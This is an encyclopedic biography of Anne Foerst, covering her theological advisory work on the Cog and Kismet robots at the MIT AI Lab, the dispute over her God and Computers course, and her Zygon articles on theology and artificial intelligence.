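# Anne Foerst: theologian at the MIT AI Lab and professor at St. Bonaventure University

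## Training in Germany and academic posts: what the records show

Anne Foerst is a German Protestant theologian who also trained in computer science, which she now teaches as a professor at St. Bonaventure University in New York State. She became known for her earlier job as theological adviser at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she worked in the roboticist Rodney Brooks's group from about 1995 to 2001. The group had begun work in 1993 on Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms, which its builders hoped would learn as an infant does. Foerst also advised on Kismet, the robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the laboratory to read and show social and emotional signals. At MIT she founded God and Computers, a course, lecture series and dialogue project on religion and computing.

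Robotics laboratories rarely employ theologians, and some people at the MIT AI Lab thought it should not. Marvin Minsky, the MIT professor who founded the laboratory in 1959, told Religion News Service (1999) that taking such a subject seriously was probably bad for young students. Brooks, who accepted Foerst into the lab, called himself a "strong atheist". In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the religion-and-science journal *Zygon*, Foerst (1996) observed that AI researchers had money and academic weight while theologians had little of either, so AI researchers had no need to talk to theologians. She justified her job to Dreifus (2000), in the *New York Times* interview *Do Androids Dream?*, by arguing that engineers who model a machine on humans have to assume something about what humans are, and theologians work on that question too.

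### Classical and embodied AI

Brooks's group was open to this argument partly because it had broken with the usual way of doing AI. Classical AI treats intelligence as software that handles symbols and rules and can run on any machine, without a humanlike body. Religion News Service gave the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers fill the software with data and complex rules for reaching decisions. Foerst (1998), in *Cog, a Humanoid Robot, and the Question of the Image of God*, adds that the founders of AI were mathematicians who found chess and theorem proving natural and took skill at them for the mark of intelligence. Feminist critics answered that other people, especially women, might have picked social skills instead.

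Embodied AI, the approach Brooks led at MIT, is based on the claim that intelligence arises only in a body that senses and acts in the world. Foerst explains that ants and horses have developed different abilities because they have different bodies and live in different surroundings. By the same reasoning, a machine needs a humanlike body to have humanlike intelligence, so the engineers gave their robot, Cog, joints that could move much as human ones do. Cog was also meant to rely on its senses more than on stored descriptions. Brooks said the world "is its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail, provided the machine senses it often enough. The human shape also made people more likely to interact with Cog as they would with a person, and Cog could learn from the contact.

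The approach also changed how the engineers built Cog, which had no central unit. Slow processors inside the joints ran the motors locally, and boards with faster processors, each able to connect with up to eight others, handled more complex behaviour. Only vision and hearing had special signal-processing chips. The group deliberately accepted slow hardware because neurons are also slow, and the brain's organisation makes up for it.

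The engineers looked to developmental psychology for the order in which Cog should learn, particularly to Jean Piaget's finding that children pass through distinct stages and are not simply adults with fewer abilities. Cog was therefore to start with what newborns learn, such as taking turns, grasping, recognising faces and coordinating hand and eye. The engineers put these skills into one robot so that each could help it learn the others.

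This was still a research programme. In 1998, Foerst reported that Cog had learned the rudiments of eye contact and grasping. In Berkeley Groks' *Deus ex Machina. Interview with Anne Foerst* (2004), she still spoke of an "old camp" that hoped to put intelligence into disembodied machines. She granted that that camp's intelligent databases served their purpose, but thought interactive technology would have to be embodied and social.

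### Degrees and ordination

St. Bonaventure University lists five German degrees for Foerst, without years: a bachelor's in theology from Wuppertal; bachelor's degrees in philosophy and in computer science, and a master's in theology, from Bonn; and a Ph.D. in theology from Bochum. The University of Adelaide's *Robots meet theology at Adelaide seminar* (2000), written for a talk Foerst gave there, lists the same subjects and universities.

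According to Dreifus's *New York Times* interview, Foerst was 34 in November 2000 and had supported herself through eight years of higher education by repairing computers. That would put her student years roughly between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. German universities did not generally award bachelor's and master's degrees then, so the American titles are best read as equivalents that someone later supplied for German examinations.

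This may account for part of the disagreement among the biographies. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Anne Foerst* gives the doctorate as a Th.D. and lists a master of divinity from the seminary of the Protestant Church in the Rhineland instead of the master's from Bonn. A speaker's biography, *Anne Foerst Ph.D*, has "Ph.D." in the heading and "Th.D." in the text below. These two biographies are almost word for word the same, so they count as a single source. Foerst's department web page and the university both use "Ph.D."

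The two doctoral titles hardly conflict. A German theological faculty normally awards a doctorate of theology, which English speakers translate either way, and everyone agrees on the subject and on Bochum. The second theology degree is less clear. The Rhineland church ran a theological college in Wuppertal, so the "seminary" may be the place that St. Bonaventure lists as the University of Wuppertal. It may equally be a separate course of practical training for the ministry, which German churches require after university. St. Bonaventure's list is safer to cite because it comes from Foerst's employer, but it does not rule out a church qualification as well as her academic degrees.

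Neither the university nor any of these biographies gives the dissertation's title, year or supervisor. German library catalogues would be the natural place to look.

Accounts of Foerst's ordination come from journalists. Dreifus calls her a Lutheran minister. Religion News Service says she "has served as an ordained minister", which leaves open whether she still held a church office in 1999. O'Brien's *Irish Times* column, *A place of mystery where the answers stop*, repeats "German Lutheran minister", but O'Brien had missed Foerst's Dublin seminar and relied on online reading, so the column adds little independent support. None of the three names the church that ordained Foerst or the year. Foerst's author notes in *Zygon* mention only her research posts, and St. Bonaventure's list of her titles and degrees does not mention ordination.

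"Lutheran" may be a simplification. The Rhineland church joins Lutheran and Reformed congregations, so if Foerst was a minister there, "Protestant" would be more exact. She probably did serve as a minister, since two news organisations reported it separately after interviewing her.

### The MIT and Harvard years

The date Foerst started at MIT is the least certain in her career, because the dates she recalls are earlier than those in the documents. In a February 2005 *Boston Globe* interview, reprinted in Glenn's *BRAINIAC Q&A (17)* (2012), Foerst says she met Brooks in 1993. She told Berkeley Groks that Cog was only a year old when she first came to MIT, which suggests 1994.

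Sources closer to the events suggest that Foerst started at the MIT AI Lab in 1995. In January 2000, the University of Adelaide wrote that she had been advising the Cog group "since 1995", and in 1999 Religion News Service reported that she had been at the laboratory for four years. Glenn writes that she was working there in the fall of 1995, when she arranged for the Harvard theologian Harvey Cox to meet Cog. Her department web page, *Dr. Foerst*, also lists a talk she gave at Harvard Divinity School in November 1995 on how to build android robots as a theologian.

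The earliest firm record of Foerst's title is an author note from December 1996, which lists her as a postdoctoral fellow in the laboratory's "Cognobotics Group". So 1995 is the best date for the start of her work there. The recollections that give earlier dates were made about ten years afterwards and may refer to first meetings or visits. Foerst credits the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum with inviting her to Cambridge, Massachusetts.

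Throughout this time she also held a post at Harvard Divinity School's Center for the Studies of Values in Public Life. The same 1996 note lists her as a postdoctoral fellow there. In March 1998 she described herself only as affiliated with the center. By September, the author note to *Embodied AI, Creation, and Cog* (Foerst, 1998) listed her as a research associate there and still a postdoctoral fellow at MIT. All three articles acknowledge funding from the German Research Society (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research, so German money supported the work between 1996 and 1998. None gives the amount or term of the grant.

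Foerst's title at MIT changed to research scientist at some point after September 1998. Religion News Service called her a research scientist in 1999, though perhaps as a description and not a formal title. *Will Robots Have Souls?* (2000), a lecture announcement from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, lists her in October 2000 as both a "research scientist" at MIT and a "research associate" at Harvard. *Anna Foerst*, an undated entry on the science-and-religion website Counterbalance, misspells her first name and gives the same two titles in the past tense.

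The Hobart and William Smith announcement also lists a book by Foerst, *Artificial Intelligence and Theology: From Mythos to Logos and Back*, supposedly published by Indiana University Press in 2000, and three more in preparation. Later biographies that name any of her books name only *God in the Machine*. The Indiana book may have been planned but never published, and it should be left off lists of her publications until someone finds a library record of it.

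### St. Bonaventure

Foerst was still at MIT when the *New York Times* published its interview with her on 7 November 2000. On 19 November 2001 she sat on a panel about technology and ethics at Washington National Cathedral. *Technology and Ethics in the 21st Century* (2002), a report by a blogger who was in the audience, introduces her as visiting professor for theology and computer science at St. Bonaventure and says she had "recently" worked at MIT. She therefore probably moved between those two dates, most likely at the start of the academic year in autumn 2001. The blogger posted the report in March 2002, so the job title could date from then, but she would still have moved by the end of that winter.

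The University of Waterloo's *Pascal Lectures 2002-2003* (2002) confirms the visiting post for September 2002 and states that God and Computers was to continue at the new university. According to Berkeley Groks, Foerst was still a visiting professor in December 2004, so the arrangement lasted at least three years.

After that, there is little dated evidence for more than a decade. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography describes Foerst as an associate professor. It also lists *God in the Machine*, which went on sale in December 2004, so it must be later than the book. The first dated mention of the rank is in *Book Explores AI, Theology* (2016), a blog post about a Spanish priest's doctoral thesis on her work. By then she was also directing the Individualized Major program. She could have been promoted to associate professor at any time between 2004 and 2016.

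St. Bonaventure University called Foerst a professor of computer science in September 2019, three years after the blog post listed her as an associate professor. In April 2022 the university also described her as department chair. Two years later, St. Bonaventure University's *Foerst to give keynote at synod of U.S. Presbyterian Church* (2024) gives her title as "program chair", while Barreto's *AI fact vs. fiction vs. the future* (2024), a report on a lecture Foerst gave that month, gives it as chair of the Department of Computer Science.

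An older St. Bonaventure University faculty entry, *Foerst, Anne* (copyright 2024), also lists Foerst as department chair. The newer entry (copyright 2026) omits that title but still lists her as professor and director of the Individualized Major program. She was probably no longer chair by then, though the university may only have shortened the entry.

The dates below are those when a source records Foerst as holding a post. They are appointment or departure dates only where the row is marked as such.

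| Date | Post or grant | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From 1995 | Theological adviser to the Cog group, MIT | University of Adelaide |
| December 1996 to September 1998 | Postdoctoral fellow, MIT AI Laboratory | Foerst, December 1996; Foerst, March 1998; Foerst, September 1998 |
| December 1996 | Postdoctoral fellow, Center for the Studies of Values in Public Life, Harvard Divinity School | Foerst, December 1996 |
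| 1996 to 1998 | DFG research funding | Foerst, December 1996; Foerst, September 1998 |
| September 1998 to October 2000 | Research associate at the same Harvard center | Foerst, September 1998; Hobart and William Smith Colleges |
| January to November 2000 | Director of God and Computers, MIT | University of Adelaide; Dreifus |
| October 2000 | Research scientist, MIT AI Laboratory | Hobart and William Smith Colleges |
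| November 2001 to December 2004 | Visiting professor of theology and computer science, St. Bonaventure | *Technology and Ethics in the 21st Century*; University of Waterloo; Berkeley Groks |
| August 2016 | Associate professor of computer science; director of the Individualized Major program | *Book Explores AI, Theology* |
| September to October 2019 | Professor of computer science; program director | St. Bonaventure University |
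| April 2022 | Professor, department chair and program director | St. Bonaventure University |
| April 2024 | Professor and department chair | Barreto |
| 2026 (copyright date) | Professor of computer science; program director | St. Bonaventure University |

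## Theological adviser at the MIT AI Lab: accounts by Foerst, colleagues and reporters

### From Weizenbaum's talk to Brooks's group

Joseph Weizenbaum, the AI professor who invited Foerst to Cambridge, had turned against much of his field. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple question-and-answer program, and then found his students using it to work through their personal problems. Foerst told Berkeley Groks that a talk Weizenbaum gave in Germany had inspired her research. She thought he hoped she would become "something of a critic of AI".

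She never did, because she thought there was "too much reason behind it". She also recognised the idea of humans behind embodied AI, which emphasises social contact and control of the body. Foerst reads the Bible as defining humans by their capacity for relationships, so she "felt very much at home". People's readiness to confide in a program had alarmed Weizenbaum, but Foerst wanted to study it, and she later used Kismet to make people notice it in themselves.

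Weizenbaum's part rests on Foerst's own account, given about ten years later, but Brooks's is better documented. Foerst told Glenn that when she met Brooks in 1993, she wanted to ask his team what it means to be human, whether humans are made in the image of God and whether a robot can be human, and that Brooks thought the questions might help their work. Brooks himself told Religion News Service that having her there was "my little attempt at getting some consciousness up about some of these issues".

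At the 1995 meeting with Cog that Foerst arranged, Harvey Cox noticed that the robot's motor-driven eyes were following his movements. He reached out and shook its hand. In her book *God in the Machine*, Foerst recalls a "collective gasp" from the Harvard theologians and MIT scientists in the room. Glenn took the story from the book, so Foerst is the only source for it.

Cox and Brooks kept talking. Mirror of Nature's *Can Humanoids Be Spiritual?* is an undated summary of a public dialogue between them, at which Foerst also spoke. Brooks predicted that once robots had emotions, people would attribute souls to them. Cox answered that in his tradition, being truly spiritual means being truly human, so the question was whether a humanoid could blush, cry or give birth. When Brooks pressed him, he said that giving robots spirituality "may not be doing them a favor". Cox ended his talk by thanking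 Brooks for the conversation they and their students had been having.

### Cog

Brooks had spent ten years on a robot based on an insect, and had planned to move on to a reptile and then a small mammal. He told Kathryn Jackson, who profiled him for *Times Higher Education*, that he realised he might not live long enough to do this and decided "to jump straight to a human being".

Cog had no legs and stood on a fixed base. Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* gives its height as 6 foot 5, so the seven feet in Glenn's column is probably rounded up. Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, who built Cog, write in *Humanoid Robots* that it started with one arm, a rudimentary visual system and 14 degrees of freedom, meaning 14 independent ways for its joints to move. It later had 22: six in each arm, seven in the head and three in the torso. Each eye held two cameras, one for sharp vision in a narrow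 field and one for peripheral vision. Cog also had two microphones, and gauges that measured the force and position of each arm joint. The engineers put springs between the motors and the arm joints so that an arm would give way when it hit a person.

The software, like the hardware, was distributed. Foerst explains that the engineers wrote many small independent programs, which let them add a new behaviour without disturbing the others. Religion News Service described a robot carrying its "brain" on its back in a laptop, but that description does not fit this design and looks like a simplification.

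Cog's training in reaching for objects followed the infant model. Reaching was hard to learn in one step because Cog had to turn a point in a two-dimensional image into settings for nine degrees of freedom. Adams and colleagues first trained Cog to move its eyes to a target and then turn its head and neck to face it, as infants learn to do before they can reach. They then trained it to convert its eye position into an arm movement, which it made by blending a few basic postures modelled on the responses of spinal neurons in frogs and rats. Cog watched where its arm went and used what it had already learned about looking to work out the error. After a few hours of unsupervised practice, it could reach the target.

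The engineers also learned from the exercise that the biological theory of basic postures explained how to blend them within the robot's starting space, but included no mechanism for reaching outside it.

For repeated movements, the engineers drove each arm joint with two simulated neurons that inhibited each other, following a model of the spinal cord. With the same settings, the arms could turn a crank, saw a block of wood, swing a pendulum or play with a Slinky. When the engineers added sound as an input, Cog could drum along with a human drummer.

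Cog sometimes looked more capable than it was. Discover reports that Breazeal once wiggled an eraser in front of the robot during filming. Cog reached for it, she wiggled it again, and Cog reached again. The tape surprised Brooks because nobody had yet programmed turn-taking, one of the infant skills on the group's list. Breazeal had made it look as if Cog was taking turns by fitting her movements around the robot's.

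Foerst told Dreifus a similar story about Matt Williamson, the graduate student who built the arms. He taught Cog to touch whatever part of its body he had just touched, and the first time it worked he ran into her office to fetch her. She said it looked "eerily human", but she was struck by how the people reacted, since Cog had done nothing unexpected.

The group completed only part of the infant programme. Around 2000, Adams and colleagues had systems that could find faces and eyes, but they were still working on detecting eye contact. When Foerst wrote about the programme in 1998, she mentioned the "likelihood of its failure" and thought the difficulties would teach people respect for the human body and mind. Discover reported a plan to put an advanced version of Kismet on Cog's shoulders, but all development of Cog had stopped by 2003, after Foerst had left. Cog is now in the MIT Museum.

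### Kismet

Breazeal began Kismet in the summer of 1997 because, as she told Discover, no one was going to treat Cog like an infant. Cog was a "huge linebacker robot" with no facial expressions and a face too high up to get close to. She had been studying child development and wanted people to help a robot as naturally as they would help a baby.

Foerst claimed some credit for the idea. She told Berkeley Groks that she had "always been saying" that humans exist only in relation to others, that she thought the group needed a purely reactive robot, and that Breazeal "had the same ideas". Discover's account, which is based on interviews with Breazeal, does not mention Foerst, so her influence on the design remains her own claim. She preferred the resulting robot to Cog, saying that once she had seen the first version, "Cog was dead to me".

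Breazeal took a spare Cog head, lengthened the neck and added a jaw. A special-effects supplier in Los Angeles sold her the eyes and advised her to make them big and blue if she wanted people to see a baby. Each pupil held a colour camera, and small motors moved the eyebrows, ears, jaw and lips.

The expressions depended on three variables that Breazeal called drives: a social drive for contact with people, a stimulation drive for toys and other objects, and a fatigue drive for sleep. Each had a normal range. If nobody paid attention to Kismet, the social drive drifted past one end of its range, and the software selected a behaviour called "seek person" and a sad face. A visitor who then tried to cheer the robot up helped bring the drive back into range. Too much activity pushed the drive past the other end, and the software switched to "avoid person", with an annoyed look and averted eyes.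 If the activity continued, Kismet could close its eyes and "sleep", which reset the drives.

Kismet responded without learning. Foerst told Dreifus that Kismet "has not yet learned" and that Cog was the robot that learned. Breazeal also said she had yet to install learning algorithms.

Visitors still reacted strongly to the robots. Breazeal told Discover that they tended to find Cog interesting but would exclaim that Kismet had smiled at them or that they had made it happy. Jackson found both robots unsettling to meet and wrote that a visitor could not help trying to get Cog's attention. Foerst noticed that audiences without technical training found Kismet more fascinating than Cog but also more frightening, because they did not want to have feelings for a "stupid machine".

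These accounts are all anecdotal. In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, the religion scholar Geraci (2007) notes that Foerst offered little empirical support for her claim that people feel both fear and fascination, and he thinks Brooks gave better grounds for it. Brooks was ambivalent about Kismet. Counterbalance quotes his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, where he called the robot "alive. Or may as well be" because people treated it that way. Later in the book, he admitted that "we do not stay fooled for long" and that people treat robots more like dust mites than like dogs.

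### What the adviser did

Foerst told Dreifus that Cog and Kismet were two of the laboratory's four projects on social and embodied robots. As adviser, she mostly asked questions. Religion News Service called her the lab's "gadfly". As an example of the assumptions she challenged, she told the news service that some scientists talked of downloading their brains into a machine to live forever, without noticing that these were "faith statements". She did not rule out that it might one day be possible. She also explained AI research to ministers and theologians, many of whom reacted to the robots with fear.

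The assumption closest to the group's daily work was that humans are machines. Foerst accepted it as a starting point, because nobody can try to rebuild a human without it. She objected only when researchers concluded that humans are nothing more than machines. In 2004 she cited Brooks as an example of the distinction, saying that he assumed at work that humans were machines but did not treat his children as machines at home. Brooks had described this himself in 1999, when he told Religion News Service that from a scientific point of view his children were "bags of skin full of molecules interacting", but that he loved them and lived with both levels. He made the same point in his dialogue with Cox.

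Foerst and Brooks differed over what a robot might lack. Foerst told Dreifus that Brooks wondered whether he was missing some "juice" even if he got everything else right. Her answer was that the juice comes from outside and emerges in social interaction. Brooks told Jackson that he did have this worry, but he hoped the missing thing would be simple and said his version of it would be an equation.

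It is less clear whether the advice changed the robots. Apart from Foerst's claim about Kismet, neither she nor Brooks named any feature that came from it in these interviews. Adams and colleagues base their design principles on psychology, neuroscience and engineering and do not mention theology. Foerst's influence was probably on how the builders talked about their work.

Foerst said the group discussed "quite frequently" at what point in a robot's development people "couldn't switch them off anymore". She took this to be a question about when a creature deserves to be treated as valuable in itself. When Dreifus asked for a date, she said "50 years down the road. At least", which means 2050 or later, but gave no calculation. In the same interview she said that even the most brilliant robot was still "dumber than an insect". Brooks had told Religion News Service the year before that he would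 not live to build a robot indistinguishable from a human.

Foerst thought the builders would have to decide. They would know what was inside the machine, so its seemingly human qualities would not frighten them. If they ever felt that it had "become something", they could be its strongest advocates.

Knowing how a robot works does prevent some mistakes. Because Brooks knew what was in the program, he could tell that Cog was not taking turns. But builders may find it hard to see anything except the parts they put in, and they have an interest in being free to switch a machine off. Foerst did not discuss either difficulty with Dreifus. Brooks told Jackson he would have succeeded "when we treat humanoids as our equals in all ways", legally and socially as well as in our hearts. By that test, everyone who deals with the robots would decide the matter, and the builders would have no special say.

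### The dispute over God and Computers

In the fall of 1997 Foerst taught a course on these questions, Course 6.915, in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. MIT News' *New 'God and Computers' lectures, course at MIT this fall* announced the course and ten accompanying public lectures, a series MIT called "ground-breaking and controversial". The course proposal had won a Templeton Award as one of the 100 best in the world on science and religion, and the six-page syllabus included Aristotle, Isaac Asimov, the theologian Paul Tillich and Brooks. The release also calls Foerst a Lutheran minister, three years before the *New York Times* did.

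Foerst wanted scientists to see that everybody has to address existential questions, that AI's answers to them are limited, and that religion therefore "might be equally valid to look at". The speakers she listed in her e-mailed *invitation to public lecture series* (1997) were nearly all scientists. Paul Penfield, the head of the department, opened with "God, the Scientist". Brooks spoke on "Artificial Humanity", the neuroscientist Francisco Varela on the science of mind, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on "The Age of Spiritual Machines". Lynn Andrea Stein, who had planned the Cog project with Brooks, spoke on free will. MIT's video archive still holds Stein's lecture (1997).

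The Christian Science Monitor's *Reassessing The Role*, published the following year, described an intense e-mail "flame war" in which Minsky wrote that the course was likely an "evangelical enterprise". Some students called the course unscientific or complained that it leaned towards "Judeo-Christian views". J. Ryan Bender, a computer science sophomore, wrote in MIT's student newspaper that the course was an insult to "one of the last bastions of rational thought".

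The programme gives little support to the charge of evangelism. According to MIT News, the speakers took part in atheist, Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish and other traditions, and one lecture dealt with the Hindu philosopher Shankara. Two years later, Minsky raised a different and stronger objection in a comment to Religion News Service. He said that appearing to take theology seriously made it look as though computer scientists considered it "a respectable contender among serious theories", and he compared it to creationism. A distinguished list of speakers does not answer that objection and, if anything, adds to the respectability he was complaining about.

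Brooks, an atheist, replied that he could think of his children as molecules and still love them, and he suspected that religious scientists did something similar. His reply supports the view that a scientist can be religious, but it does not show that theology belongs in an engineering course. Foerst conceded that Minsky was "right to be suspicious", because some theologians were hostile to technology and would not consider the questions AI raised.

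Foerst's own account of the conflict is much more dramatic. She told Berkeley Groks in 2004 that there had been "a real war", in which people tried to get rid of her, called her psychologically deluded and said she would destroy MIT's objectivity. She said that for at least a year, people turned to look at her whenever someone mentioned evolution, because colleagues could not imagine a theologian who had no trouble with it. She was hurt at the time, she said, but had "tons of supporters".

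The reports from the 1990s confirm the hostility and Minsky's part in it, but not an attempt to end Foerst's appointment. Religion News Service wrote about attacks on the course but mentioned no threat to her post, and she stayed at the laboratory for about four more years. Some people may well have wanted her gone without taking formal action.

Another story about Minsky also comes from Foerst. O'Brien found it online and retold it in an *Irish Times* column. Foerst was working as a counsellor at a cancer centre for children, where parents kept asking why their child was ill. She told Minsky that a complete genetic and environmental explanation would not answer their question. He replied that if he knew exactly how the brain worked, he could erase both the question and the grief. The remark fits Minsky's published dislike of religious explanation, but its wording depends on Foerst's memory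 and O'Brien's summary.

### Knuth's lectures

The course continued despite the protest, with a second lecture series in the fall of 1998. MIT News listed the psychologist Steven Pinker and Alex Pentland, academic head of the Media Laboratory, among the speakers. For 1999 Foerst gave the whole series to Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*. Her announcement, *Things a Computer Scientist Rarely Talks About* (1999), listed six lectures between 6 October and 8 December, with a panel discussion in November.

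Knuth was a Lutheran who had written a book on chapter 3, verse 16 of each book of the Bible. In the opening lecture, later printed in a book with the same title as the series (Knuth 2001), he said his first reaction to the invitation was "No way, this is impossible". He accepted because he had long felt that there was little writing on theology for people like him, and because as an amateur, "a user, not a developer" of theology, he could testify, as no theologian could, that theologians had "basically done a good job".

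In a 2006 interview for *Giving a lecture series on science and religion at MIT*, Knuth recalled that he prepared only half of each session and left the rest to questions, so that if it went badly, he had at least tried. The hall held about 400 people, and the first lecture was standing room only, although Jesse Ventura was speaking in Boston the same day. According to his publisher's page for *Things a Computer Scientist Rarely Talks About*, tens of thousands of people regularly watched the live broadcasts.

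Two years after printing Bender's protest, MIT's student newspaper covered Knuth under the headline "Computer God talks about God", as The Christian Century noted in its review of the book. Foerst wrote the introduction to the book, which also contains a panel discussion between Knuth and other computer scientists, including Guy Steele and Mitch Kapor.

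## Journal articles on theology and AI, and the published replies

Foerst wrote two articles for *Zygon* that give her fullest answer to people who thought theology did not belong in an AI laboratory. In December 1996 she argued that AI researchers and theologians both start from assumptions they cannot prove. In March 1998 she applied this idea to Cog and the image of God. Three scholars responded to the 1998 article in the June issue, and Foerst answered them in September.

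### "Walking the Boundary" (1996)

Foerst starts from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the examples, laws, values and untested assumptions that hold a scientific community together. Scientists adopt a new paradigm mainly because it solves problems the old one could not, but Kuhn thought that simplicity, a colleague's reputation and even religion could also sway them, citing Kepler, whose sun worship led him towards Copernicus. Foerst concludes that every field has unproved presuppositions. She writes that theologians' presuppositions are obvious, while AI researchers overlook their own because they believe science is objective.

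AI researchers want to build useful tools, and they also hope to learn about human intelligence by building intelligent machines. She finds AI's presupposition in the second aim. She argues that it can work only if humans and machines could in principle have the same structure, which she calls isomorphism. Isomorphism in turn depends on the belief that the empirical world is the only one there is. She grants that there is evidence for isomorphism, but thinks nobody can prove or disprove that belief.

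The research does not require this much, since Cog's engineers could have found the gap in the biological theory of arm movement whatever they believed about the soul. Foerst's description fits Brooks better than AI as a whole.

The theological half of the argument comes from Paul Tillich, who lectured at MIT while teaching at Harvard Divinity School. Tillich thought that everyone has opposed wishes, and he traced morality, culture and religion to the tensions between them. In his view, people cannot keep these wishes in balance and instead ignore one side and make the other absolute, which he called sin. He preferred that old word to "estrangement" because "estrangement" sounds like something that merely happens to people, when they also estrange themselves through what they do every day.

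| Tillich's polarity | Opposed fears | How AI explains the tension, according to Foerst |
|---|---|---|
| Individualization and participation | Losing one's social ties; losing one's individuality | A person is a system, and a community is a larger system made of persons |
| Dynamics and form | Losing one's roots; getting stuck in a rut | Change may be chaotic and hard to predict, but it is still mechanical |
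| Freedom and fate | Being responsible for one's decisions; being under someone else's control | Free will is an illusion, which survives because nobody can fully predict behaviour |

AI thus explains away all three tensions, but Foerst thinks it creates another. Tillich separated selves from things, whereas researchers who hope for humanlike computers give a thing a self. When they try to analyse humans completely, they also turn humans, including themselves, into things.

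Foerst rejects the theological conclusion her argument leads up to, that the AI worldview is a product of sin and therefore false. AI researchers would feel misunderstood and fall back on their own assumptions, and the two sides would be no closer than before. She also thinks nobody can prove the AI view of humans wrong, because it is consistent and fits what biologists keep finding out about hormones and the brain. A further reason, which she does not give, is that a belief may be true even if fear leads people to it.

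Foerst bases her solution on Martin Luther's doctrine of justification, which holds that God accepts people as they are, before they have done anything to earn it. She argues that people who feel insecure cling to one worldview, while those who feel safe in God's acceptance have the "courage to doubt" their own and can even doubt that any god exists. She asks theologians and AI researchers to admit that their reasoning is circular and that hopes and fears tie them to their disciplines, and then to doubt their own views while staying convinced of them. Theologians would accept that they cannot explain how the brain works, and AI researchers would accept that they cannot say what life means.

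The proposal gives theologians a reason to take the risk, but it gives an atheist like Brooks much less reason, because the courage to doubt comes from faith in God. Foerst writes that "in being justified, both sides will learn from each other", but calling both sides "justified" already describes the atheist in theological terms.

### The Cartesian and symbolic approaches

The 1998 article starts from a standard list of four ways science and religion can relate, which John Haught, adapting Ian Barbour, named conflict, contrast, contact and confirmation. Foerst argues that all four assume an objective world that people can analyse and describe, and she calls this the Cartesian approach. In a conflict, each side claims to have the only true description of the world. People who prefer contrast give each field its own part of the same reality, and people who prefer contact want to combine the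 two fields into one picture. In confirmation, theologians support scientists' trust that the universe is orderly enough to understand.

Her alternative, the symbolic approach, treats scientific and religious accounts of humans as stories that can enrich each other. She borrowed from constructivists such as the biologist Humberto Maturana, who held that people construct all knowledge socially. But she would not reject objective reality, because that would put all empirical evidence in doubt. She proposed only to set the Cartesian assumption aside playfully and see how the conversation changed.

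Her main example is the Kanizsa triangle, a figure from the psychology of perception. It consists of three circles, each with a piece missing. Viewers see a triangle lying across the gaps, although nobody has drawn one. In Cartesian terms, only the incomplete circles are there. But for anyone who sees the triangle, it is as real as the circles, and there is no point in arguing about it with someone who doesn't see it.

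The figure is good evidence that perception adds to what is on the page, but it is a weaker model for religion. Nearly everyone sees the triangle, and anyone can check with a magnifying glass that it has no drawn edges. People do not agree about God in that way, and they have no similar check.

### The image of God as a promise

Genesis says that God made humans in his image but does not define the phrase. The church fathers identified the image with the highest part of a human being, the seat of reason and virtue, and many modern accounts identify it with some human ability. Engineers who build a machine with that ability then threaten the doctrine.

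Foerst avoids this by following Luther, who understood the image as an expression of the relationship between God and humans, and the German theologian Oswald Bayer, who called God's statement performative. J. L. Austin had used that word for utterances that do what they say. Saying "I promise you," for example, creates a new relationship. Foerst likewise reads the image of God as God's promise to start and maintain a relationship with humans. Unlike ordinary promises, God's takes effect only if the listener trusts the speaker. She therefore considers it a mistake to ask for outside evidence of the promise, since its truth lies within the relationship.

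She draws three lessons from the story. God has chosen humans as partners, which gives every person dignity. Human "dominion" over animals means responsibility for them, because humans are part of creation too. People need community, because God made man and woman together in his image.

If the image of God is not an ability, it does not make humans different in kind from animals, and Foerst concludes that it cannot set them apart from machines either. Theologians therefore have no reason to want Cog to fail. She suggests that the robot shows the imagination God gave its builders, and that building it need not be an attempt to play God. But the argument does not establish that a robot could be in the image of God, because the image is a promise that God makes to humankind in Genesis. Foerst later took up the standing of robots in an account of personhood based on the stories communities tell.

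### Provisional belief and the prediction about Cog

Her critics thought she expected too much of Cog. Foerst replied that she expected it to fail, because Brooks's insect robots were among the best anyone had built, yet they compared badly with real insects, and humans are far more complex. She still thought Cog had a better chance than any earlier AI project.

Foerst had deliberately kept this out of the argument. A theologian who wants to talk to AI researchers can argue from theology, argue from some level above both fields, or join the researchers and learn to think as they do. Foerst chose the third approach, which Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar had used in their study of laboratory life. It required her to accept, for the time being, that Cog could in principle become humanlike.

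She also warned against arguing from what machines cannot yet do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had published *What Computers Can't Do*, then had to give up many of the limits it claimed and called the next version *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Commentators had treated chess as the ultimate limit for machines, but after Deep Blue beat the world champion, many of them decided that chess had never been so special. Foerst expected that anyone who argued from a difference in kind between humans and machines would have to revise their claims in the same way.

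Her prediction about Cog was right, but the failure of one robot built with 1990s technology is weak evidence against the possibility of a humanlike machine, which she had agreed to accept as a premise.

One claim in the reply fits poorly with the March article. Foerst now writes that the image of God and the AI view of humans are "mutually exclusive" if both are taken as fact. Yet if the image is a promise, God could make that promise to a creature that works entirely by mechanism. The promise conflicts instead with the belief that there is no God, and calling both accounts stories does not remove that disagreement.

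### Gerhart and Russell's objections

In *Cog Is to Us as We Are to God* (1998), Mary Gerhart, who taught religious studies, and Allan Melvin Russell, an emeritus professor of physics, used the robot Cog to criticize Foerst's theology. They argued that if Cog must resemble humans in order to relate to them, humans should need some real likeness to God in order to relate to God. Foerst had reduced that likeness to a promise, which seemed to them "rather like picking up a puppy at the pound". They thought her definition of the image of God sounded more like the biblical idea of a covenant, and they reported that scholars take the word "image" to mean an exact replica.

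Foerst called the parallel fruitful but said she had left it out because it assumes that God exists, which Cog's builders did not believe. That explains the omission but does not defend her own reading, because a promise from God also assumes that God exists. She also did not discuss the word "image" again. Gerhart and Russell went too far when they said she seemed not to consider biblical scholars, since she cites the Genesis commentator Claus Westermann for one of the lines they quote, about God creating beings who "listen and answer". Their main point still holds, because an image is ordinarily a likeness and Foerst never explained why Genesis would use that word for a promise.

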